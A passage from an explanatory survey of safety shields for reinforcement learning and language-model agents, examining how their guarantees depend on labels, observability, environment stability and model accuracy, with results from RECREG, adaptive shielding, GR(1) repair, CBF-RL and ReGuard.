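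For tasks with images, Goodall and Belardinelli built RECREG on DreamerV3, the learned simulator they had used for their earlier model-based shield. They fixed the limit at 0.01 for every step, which adds up to 1 after 100 steps, so the safety theorem gives no protection. In the submarine game Seaquest, the agent had to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG averaged a return of 2,700 and a violation rate of 0.00025, compared with 2,440 and 0.0018 for plain DreamerV3. The earlier shield did about as well, with 2,480 and 0.0002. In three robot navigation tasks, RECREG reduced the violation rate by a factor of 9 to 23, but also reduced the return by a fifth to three fifths.

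## When the model behind the guarantee is wrong

The bounds in the previous sections hold for a model of the environment. They hold for the environment itself only if four premises are true:

- The designer has labelled every failure state as a failure.
- The agent can tell which state it is in.
- The environment still behaves as it did when the designer modelled it or the agent collected its data.
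- The learned model or safety critic is as accurate as the theorem assumes.

The table shows what happens in the ledge example when one premise at a time is false. The robot uses the known-model budget shield with an overall limit of 0.05, which allows two crossings when the shield uses the correct risk of 0.02 per crossing.

| False premise | What goes wrong | Risk per crossing in the shield's model | Crossings allowed | True probability of a fall |
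|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Half of all falls break the radio, and the log lists them as lost connections | 0.01 | 5 | 0.096 |
| Observation | The robot's camera cannot detect ice on the ledge | 0.001 | 51 | 0.64 |
| No change | Wear has raised the true risk to 0.05 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.098 |
| Accuracy | A neural network underestimates the risk | 0.005 | 10 | 0.18 |

In every row, the safety theorem still holds for the shield's model, where the failure probability is at most 0.05. Some of the earlier bounds include error terms that cover the last row, but only if the designer knows how large the error can be.

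### Missing labels and hidden states

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that a shield can keep an agent out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. For a robot that works from camera images, the labels usually come from a trained classifier. *AnySafe* (2025) says the classifier's set of failures is normally fixed after training. It proposes a filter that lets the user specify a new constraint while the robot is running, and that counts a situation as a failure if it is similar enough to the specified one. The user can then add a forgotten failure, but the bound still depends on the similarity threshold, because too strict a threshold leaves some failures out.

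The ice example in the second row shows how even a large dataset can give a wrong estimate when it leaves out information that affected how the data were collected. Suppose the ledge is icy one day in five, and the robot has a 10% risk of falling when it crosses on ice and none otherwise, so the average risk is 2%. A person who can see the ice steers the robot during data collection and crosses only on dry days. After 3,000 crossings without a fall, the 95% upper bound on the risk is 0.1%. The shield then lets the robot cross once a day, whatever the weather. Collecting more data in the same way would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

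Learned representations create the same problem. A neural network called an encoder compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers, the latent, and the shield bases its decisions on the latent. As *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out, a safe and an unsafe state can share a latent, and the shield must then treat them alike. A designer can allow for this by adding a safety margin equal to the largest difference in safety between states that share a latent. This margin is added to the one for model error, and it makes the shield block some safe actions.

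Testing the model's predictions may not reveal the problem. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) shows that a certificate can rate an unsafe physical state as safe even when the model has no detectable error. For example, a robot might shuttle between the base and the corridor while its battery slowly overheats. If the latent records only the robot's position, the model predicts every next latent perfectly until the battery catches fire. The paper connects the existence of a valid certificate to detectability, a condition from control theory which roughly means that anything the measurements miss dies away by itself. The robot example doesn't meet this condition because the battery's heat builds up instead.

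*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) found in experiments that safety controllers that use latent world models can learn unsafe policies when the latent state lacks information needed to judge safety. Designers can train the encoder to predict the safety labels as well as future images, but this cannot recover information that the sensors never collected.

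### Adapting to a changed environment

Some changes are easier to handle because they affect everything the robot does. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) studies robots whose friction, mass, damping, inertia and gravity vary from one episode to the next. The robot cannot measure these parameters but can infer their effect from how it moves.

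The method predicts the next state as a weighted sum:

predicted s′ = b₁ · g₁(s, a) + b₂ · g₂(s, a) + … + b_k · g_k(s, a)

The functions g are neural networks, trained beforehand on 1,000 episodes with varied parameters. Only the weights b change during use, and the robot computes them from recent transitions by least squares. For a sliding puck, the next speed might be b₁ times the current speed plus b₂ times the push. If the puck slows from 10 to 7 without a push, b₁ is 0.7. If a push of 1 moves it from rest to a speed of 0.5, b₂ is 0.5. The model has no explicit friction term. The policy also receives the weights as an input, so it can adapt without retraining.

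The shield lets the policy act freely when the robot is too far from any obstacle to reach one in the next step. Closer in, it samples several actions from the policy, predicts the result of each, and accepts those for which

predicted safety margin − 2LΓ > 0

where L limits how fast the margin can change with position. Γ is an error allowance, which appears twice because the predictions for both the robot and the obstacle can be wrong. If no action passes, the shield picks the one with the highest score.

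The allowance comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to bound the next one. With 100 past errors and a tolerance δ of 0.02, Γ is the second-largest error. The bound is valid if past and future errors are interchangeable, which they are not when the robot keeps moving into new situations. Kwon and colleagues therefore use an adaptive version that adjusts Γ as new errors come in. For the first 100 steps of each episode, their method collects errors without applying the allowance.

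Their theorem concerns the average cost, the long-run share of steps on which the robot violates the safety rule:

1. Assume that the prediction error at each step is at most Γ with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. If some action passes the check, the robot violates the rule only if the error exceeds Γ, which has a probability of at most δ.
3. If no action passes, count the step as a violation. Let ε̄ be the long-run share of such steps.
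4. The average cost is then at most δ + ε̄(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.02 and ε̄ = 0, the bound is 2% of steps, or 20 violations in a 1,000-step episode. If no action passes on a tenth of the steps (ε̄ = 0.1), the bound rises to 11.8%. The theorem puts no limit on ε̄ below 1. The shield looks only one or two steps ahead, so a fast car may pass every check until it is too close to stop. The first step is also an assumption about the adaptive method, which the paper does not prove.

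Kwon and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots with four tasks each. The next table gives the percentage of steps with a violation late in training. RCPO is a method for constrained MDPs. Training also penalized the shielded agents for actions with high expected cost, and their range covers versions that sampled 5, 10, 20 or 50 actions.

| Task | RCPO | Shielded agents |
|---|---|---|
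| Point robot, goal | 2.50 | 1.96 to 2.34 |
| Point robot, button | 1.69 | 1.58 to 2.43 |
| Point robot, push | 0.63 | 0.51 to 0.90 |
| Point robot, circle | 2.47 | 1.38 to 2.16 |
| Car, goal | 2.23 | 1.84 to 2.65 |
| Car, button | 1.89 | 1.52 to 1.99 |
| Car, push | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.86 |
| Car, circle | 1.58 | 1.28 to 1.88 |

On each task, at least one of the shield's four versions beat RCPO, but all four did so on only two tasks. Sampling more actions did not reliably help, which Kwon and colleagues attribute mainly to prediction errors. RCPO's violation rates were at most 2.5%, so a 2% bound would be a modest guarantee even if its assumptions held.

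The better evidence comes from tests with more obstacles and with parameters outside the training range. In these tests, the combined method kept a good balance between reward and violations on all the tasks, while the competing methods that stayed safe lost much of their reward. Kwon and colleagues still warn of "false confidence" if users trust the guarantee when the training data cover extreme conditions poorly.

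### Repairing a false assumption

A classical shield's model consists of logical rules, so it has no weights to adjust when it is wrong. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) write these rules in GR(1) and change them when the environment breaks one. GR(1) is a type of temporal logic in which every specification has the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the system will satisfy these guarantees".

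One of their examples is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. The specification has two assumptions and two guarantees:

- **Assumptions:** two steps of pumping bring high water down, and high water never occurs together with methane.
- **Guarantees:** the pump runs after high water, and it stays off after methane, which it could ignite.

If high water and methane do occur together, the guarantees contradict each other. A classical shield's guarantee lapses once the environment breaks an assumption, so the original shield provides no protection when the mine is most dangerous.

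A monitor compares each step with the assumptions. When it finds a violation, it pauses the agent and starts a repair:

1. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened. Here it drops the rule that high water and methane never coincide.
2. A second program checks whether the system can still satisfy all the guarantees.
3. If it cannot, the second program produces an example of how the environment could force a violation, and the first uses it to weaken a guarantee. The pump now has to run only after high water without methane.
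4. The second program computes a new shield from the repaired rules.

The soundness theorem states that the new assumptions allow the observed events, that the system can satisfy the new guarantees, that neither set is stricter than before, and that the agent can continue from its current state. However, a specification with no guarantees would also meet these conditions. The procedure tries smaller changes first, but it may have to give up something important. Under the repaired specification for the mine, water can keep rising while methane is present. The choice to risk a flood rather than an explosion came from a judgement about which was worse, which could not be derived from the logic.

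Georgescu and colleagues trained agents in a mine where the assumptions held, then tested them where high water and methane could occur together. The original shield allowed any action when its guarantees conflicted.

| Controller | Reward in the changed mine | Episodes that satisfied the repaired guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| Agent with the original shield | −747 | 0% |
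| Agent with the adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |
| Fixed controller with the repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |

The agent thus earned nearly as much reward with the adaptive shield as with the original one. The perfect score applies only to the weaker, repaired guarantees, since no controller could satisfy the original ones.

In Seaquest, the submarine's oxygen fell by one unit per step in training. In the test, the rate doubled once the oxygen level reached 48 out of 64. The original shield failed in every test episode, but the adaptive shield kept the submarine from running out of oxygen in all of them. Even so, the average reward fell from 225 in training to 59.

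A shield can be repaired in time only if a violation shows up before it is fatal, and the timing of the change helped here. The submarine moves 4 units of depth per step, so after leaving the surface with a full tank it can be only about 16 steps down when its oxygen reaches 48. It still has enough to return, which takes about 32 units at the doubled rate. If the rate had doubled at 20 units, the original shield could have let the submarine go 19 steps down, where it would have needed 38 units to get back, and no change to the rules could have saved it.

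Some assumptions can be false without a violation ever being observed. To guarantee that high water eventually clears, the designers had to assume that methane will, again and again, be absent for two steps in a row. No finite record can disprove this, because those two steps might still come. Georgescu and colleagues suggest that the monitor issue a warning after a long wait instead of starting a repair.

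### Removing the filter from a humanoid robot

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations. In *CBF-RL* (2025, revised 2026), Yang, Werner and colleagues tested a related method on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. They trained the robot with a safety filter, then let it walk without one, because a filter needs accurate estimates of the robot's state, which noisy sensors do not provide, and because computing power on the robot is limited.

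The filter uses a control barrier function h, such as the distance to an obstacle. It changes the proposed velocity v as little as possible so that

∇h · v ≥ −αh

For a fixed obstacle, this means the robot's approach speed can be at most α times the remaining distance. With α = 1 per second, the limit is 2 metres per second at a distance of 2 metres and 0.5 metres per second at half a metre. A simple formula gives the corrected velocity, so the filter is fast enough to run in thousands of simulations at once. The training reward also includes a penalty for proposals that the filter has to correct.

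The theorem in *CBF-RL* deals with the fact that a simulator moves in steps of length Δt. For a point whose velocity the controller sets directly, it proves that after k steps

h ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏ · h₀ − μ / (αΔt)

where h₀ is the starting value and μ is the largest error from treating h as a straight line over one step. The last term shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter, so the point can cross the safety boundary only slightly. The result requires a smooth h, whereas the navigation test uses the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall, which has kinks where two are equally near. It also covers only the filtered point. The paper proves nothing about the walking robot's full body or about a policy running without the filter.

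What happens without the filter therefore has to be observed. In the navigation test, a simulated agent had to reach a goal among obstacles in 1,000 random layouts. The table gives its success rates.

| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | | 91.9% |
| Neither | | 51.4% |

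The agent trained with only the filter did worse without it than an agent that had never had one. It had learned to rely on the filter's corrections because it was not penalized for proposing unsafe actions. Adding that penalty fixed most of the problem. The penalty alone worked almost as well as the penalty and filter together, and the difference of 0.8 percentage points could be chance. When the agent's motion was randomly disturbed, the difference grew to about 4 points. The agent trained with only the penalty was also less safe during training.

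Removing the filter raised the share of unsuccessful runs from 1% to 7.3% even for the best agent, so designers have good reason to keep the filter running when they can.

The real robot avoided obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It climbed stairs indoors and outdoors, sensing only its own joints and movements. On stairs 30 cm high, a policy trained without the filter and penalty caught its feet and stumbled, while the new policy climbed up and down. These tests show that the behaviour can transfer from simulation to a physical machine, but Yang and colleagues report trajectories and photographs, not failure rates. Even 100 runs without a fall would only show, with 95% confidence, that the risk per run is below about 3%.

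### Guardrails for language-model agents

Language models now operate software and make purchases, so researchers have started to build safety filters for them too. An ordinary guardrail blocks any model output it classifies as unacceptable. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in the 2026 proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI) argues that refusing to act can itself be dangerous, for example when a model is driving towards an obstacle and has to steer away.

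Their guardrail, ReGuard, works with the following definitions:

- **State:** the language model's internal encoding z of the text it has received and the actions it has taken.
- **Action:** the text it produces, such as "steer left".
- **Failure:** an outcome in the world, such as a collision or a shopping cart over budget. A margin ℓ is positive before failure and negative after it.

ReGuard learns a value Q(z, a), the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it takes action a and then acts as safely as possible. Training uses the discounted Hamilton-Jacobi equation described earlier, but with the best next action in place of a fixed policy and with positive values meaning safe. Both parts of the filter use Q. The guardrail intervenes if Q is negative for the proposed action, and it replaces that action with one that has a higher Q. Because training rewards only the eventual outcome,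 a refusal that leads to a crash scores as badly as a wrong turn. Pandya and colleagues trained ReGuard by fine-tuning a small, one-billion-parameter model, and the same guardrail could protect larger models without access to their weights.

In the first test, each guardrail drove a simulated car by itself. ReGuard reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A guardrail with direct access to the car's true state failed in 13.2%. General-purpose models without special training failed far more often, though these were models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, for example, failed in 59.4% of runs.

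Comparing ReGuard with a refusing guardrail supports the argument for recovery. When each protected other driving models, the refusing guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation stopped whenever it refused, and it did not help more cars reach the goal. Adding a recovery policy to it made little difference, because its monitor could detect a crash only one step ahead, when it was often too late to steer away. ReGuard's monitor was trained together with its recovery policy, so it intervened while that policy could still help.

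In the shopping test, an agent had a few steps to bring a cart below $50. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight carts, while the small models managed four or five. Eight carts are too few to rank them reliably. In a third test, ReGuard advised a simulated driver, played by another language model, and reduced the failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4%. ReGuard was given the correct manoeuvre, so the test measured its ability to persuade the driver, not to recognise the danger. With a driver who listened only to urgent advice, failures fell from 67.8% to 57.1%.

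Pandya and colleagues define the set of safe states exactly, but no theorem limits the failure probability of the guardrail they trained. Several parts of the earlier proofs are missing:

- Nothing bounds the error of the learned values. Among proposed actions from which ReGuard's own recovery policy went on to fail, the monitor had judged 44% to be safe.
- The definition treats each encoding as a single state of the world, although a text description can fit both a safe state and an unsafe one.
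- In a random environment, the underlying equation averages over possible next observations, so good outcomes can outweigh a rare disaster. If reaching the base has a value of 1 and falling off the ledge −1, a crossing averages 0.96 and looks safe.
- At run time, ReGuard samples its words from a blend of the safety values and the original model's preferences, so it can choose an unsafe action even if the values are exact.

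The method also needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, and it covers only the failures specified before training. A simulator can count collisions, but few could predict whether an email will damage someone's reputation.

### Testing the premises

A sceptic could conclude that a guarantee about a model gives little assurance about the world. The probability in the theorem excludes the chance that the model itself is wrong, which may be much larger. If a shield has a proven failure probability of 0.001 but there is a 5% chance that a label is missing, the system's real risk may be well above 0.1%. The missing label is also likely to be for a kind of accident that nobody anticipated.

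Georgescu and colleagues reply that leaving assumptions unstated does not remove them. An agent without a shield also depends on the environment staying as it was in training, but nobody has written this assumption down, so no monitor can check it. When the pump's shield fails, an engineer can find the false rule and see what replaced it, but could not learn this from a reward curve.

This reply is convincing for assumptions that a system can test without failing. A robot can measure friction on every ordinary step, and a submarine can compare its oxygen gauge with the expected rate. Counting failures is a much worse test. To distinguish a 5% risk of falling from a 2% risk, with a 5% chance of error either way, the robot would have to cross the ledge roughly 400 times and would fall 8 to 20 times, but the shield in the first table allows only two crossings. A designer who worries about wear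 should therefore monitor something that changes before the robot falls, such as how far its feet slip.

A system can pass every available test even though its model lacks a label, omits a quantity that no sensor records, or leaves out an event too rare to have occurred yet. Independent accident reports or an extra sensor may expose the error, but a more careful proof from the same model cannot. Kwon and colleagues recommend treating a shield as one of several layers of protection, testing it under harder conditions than it was designed for, and reporting how often it intervenes. A sudden rise in interventions can be an early sign that the world no longer matches the model.
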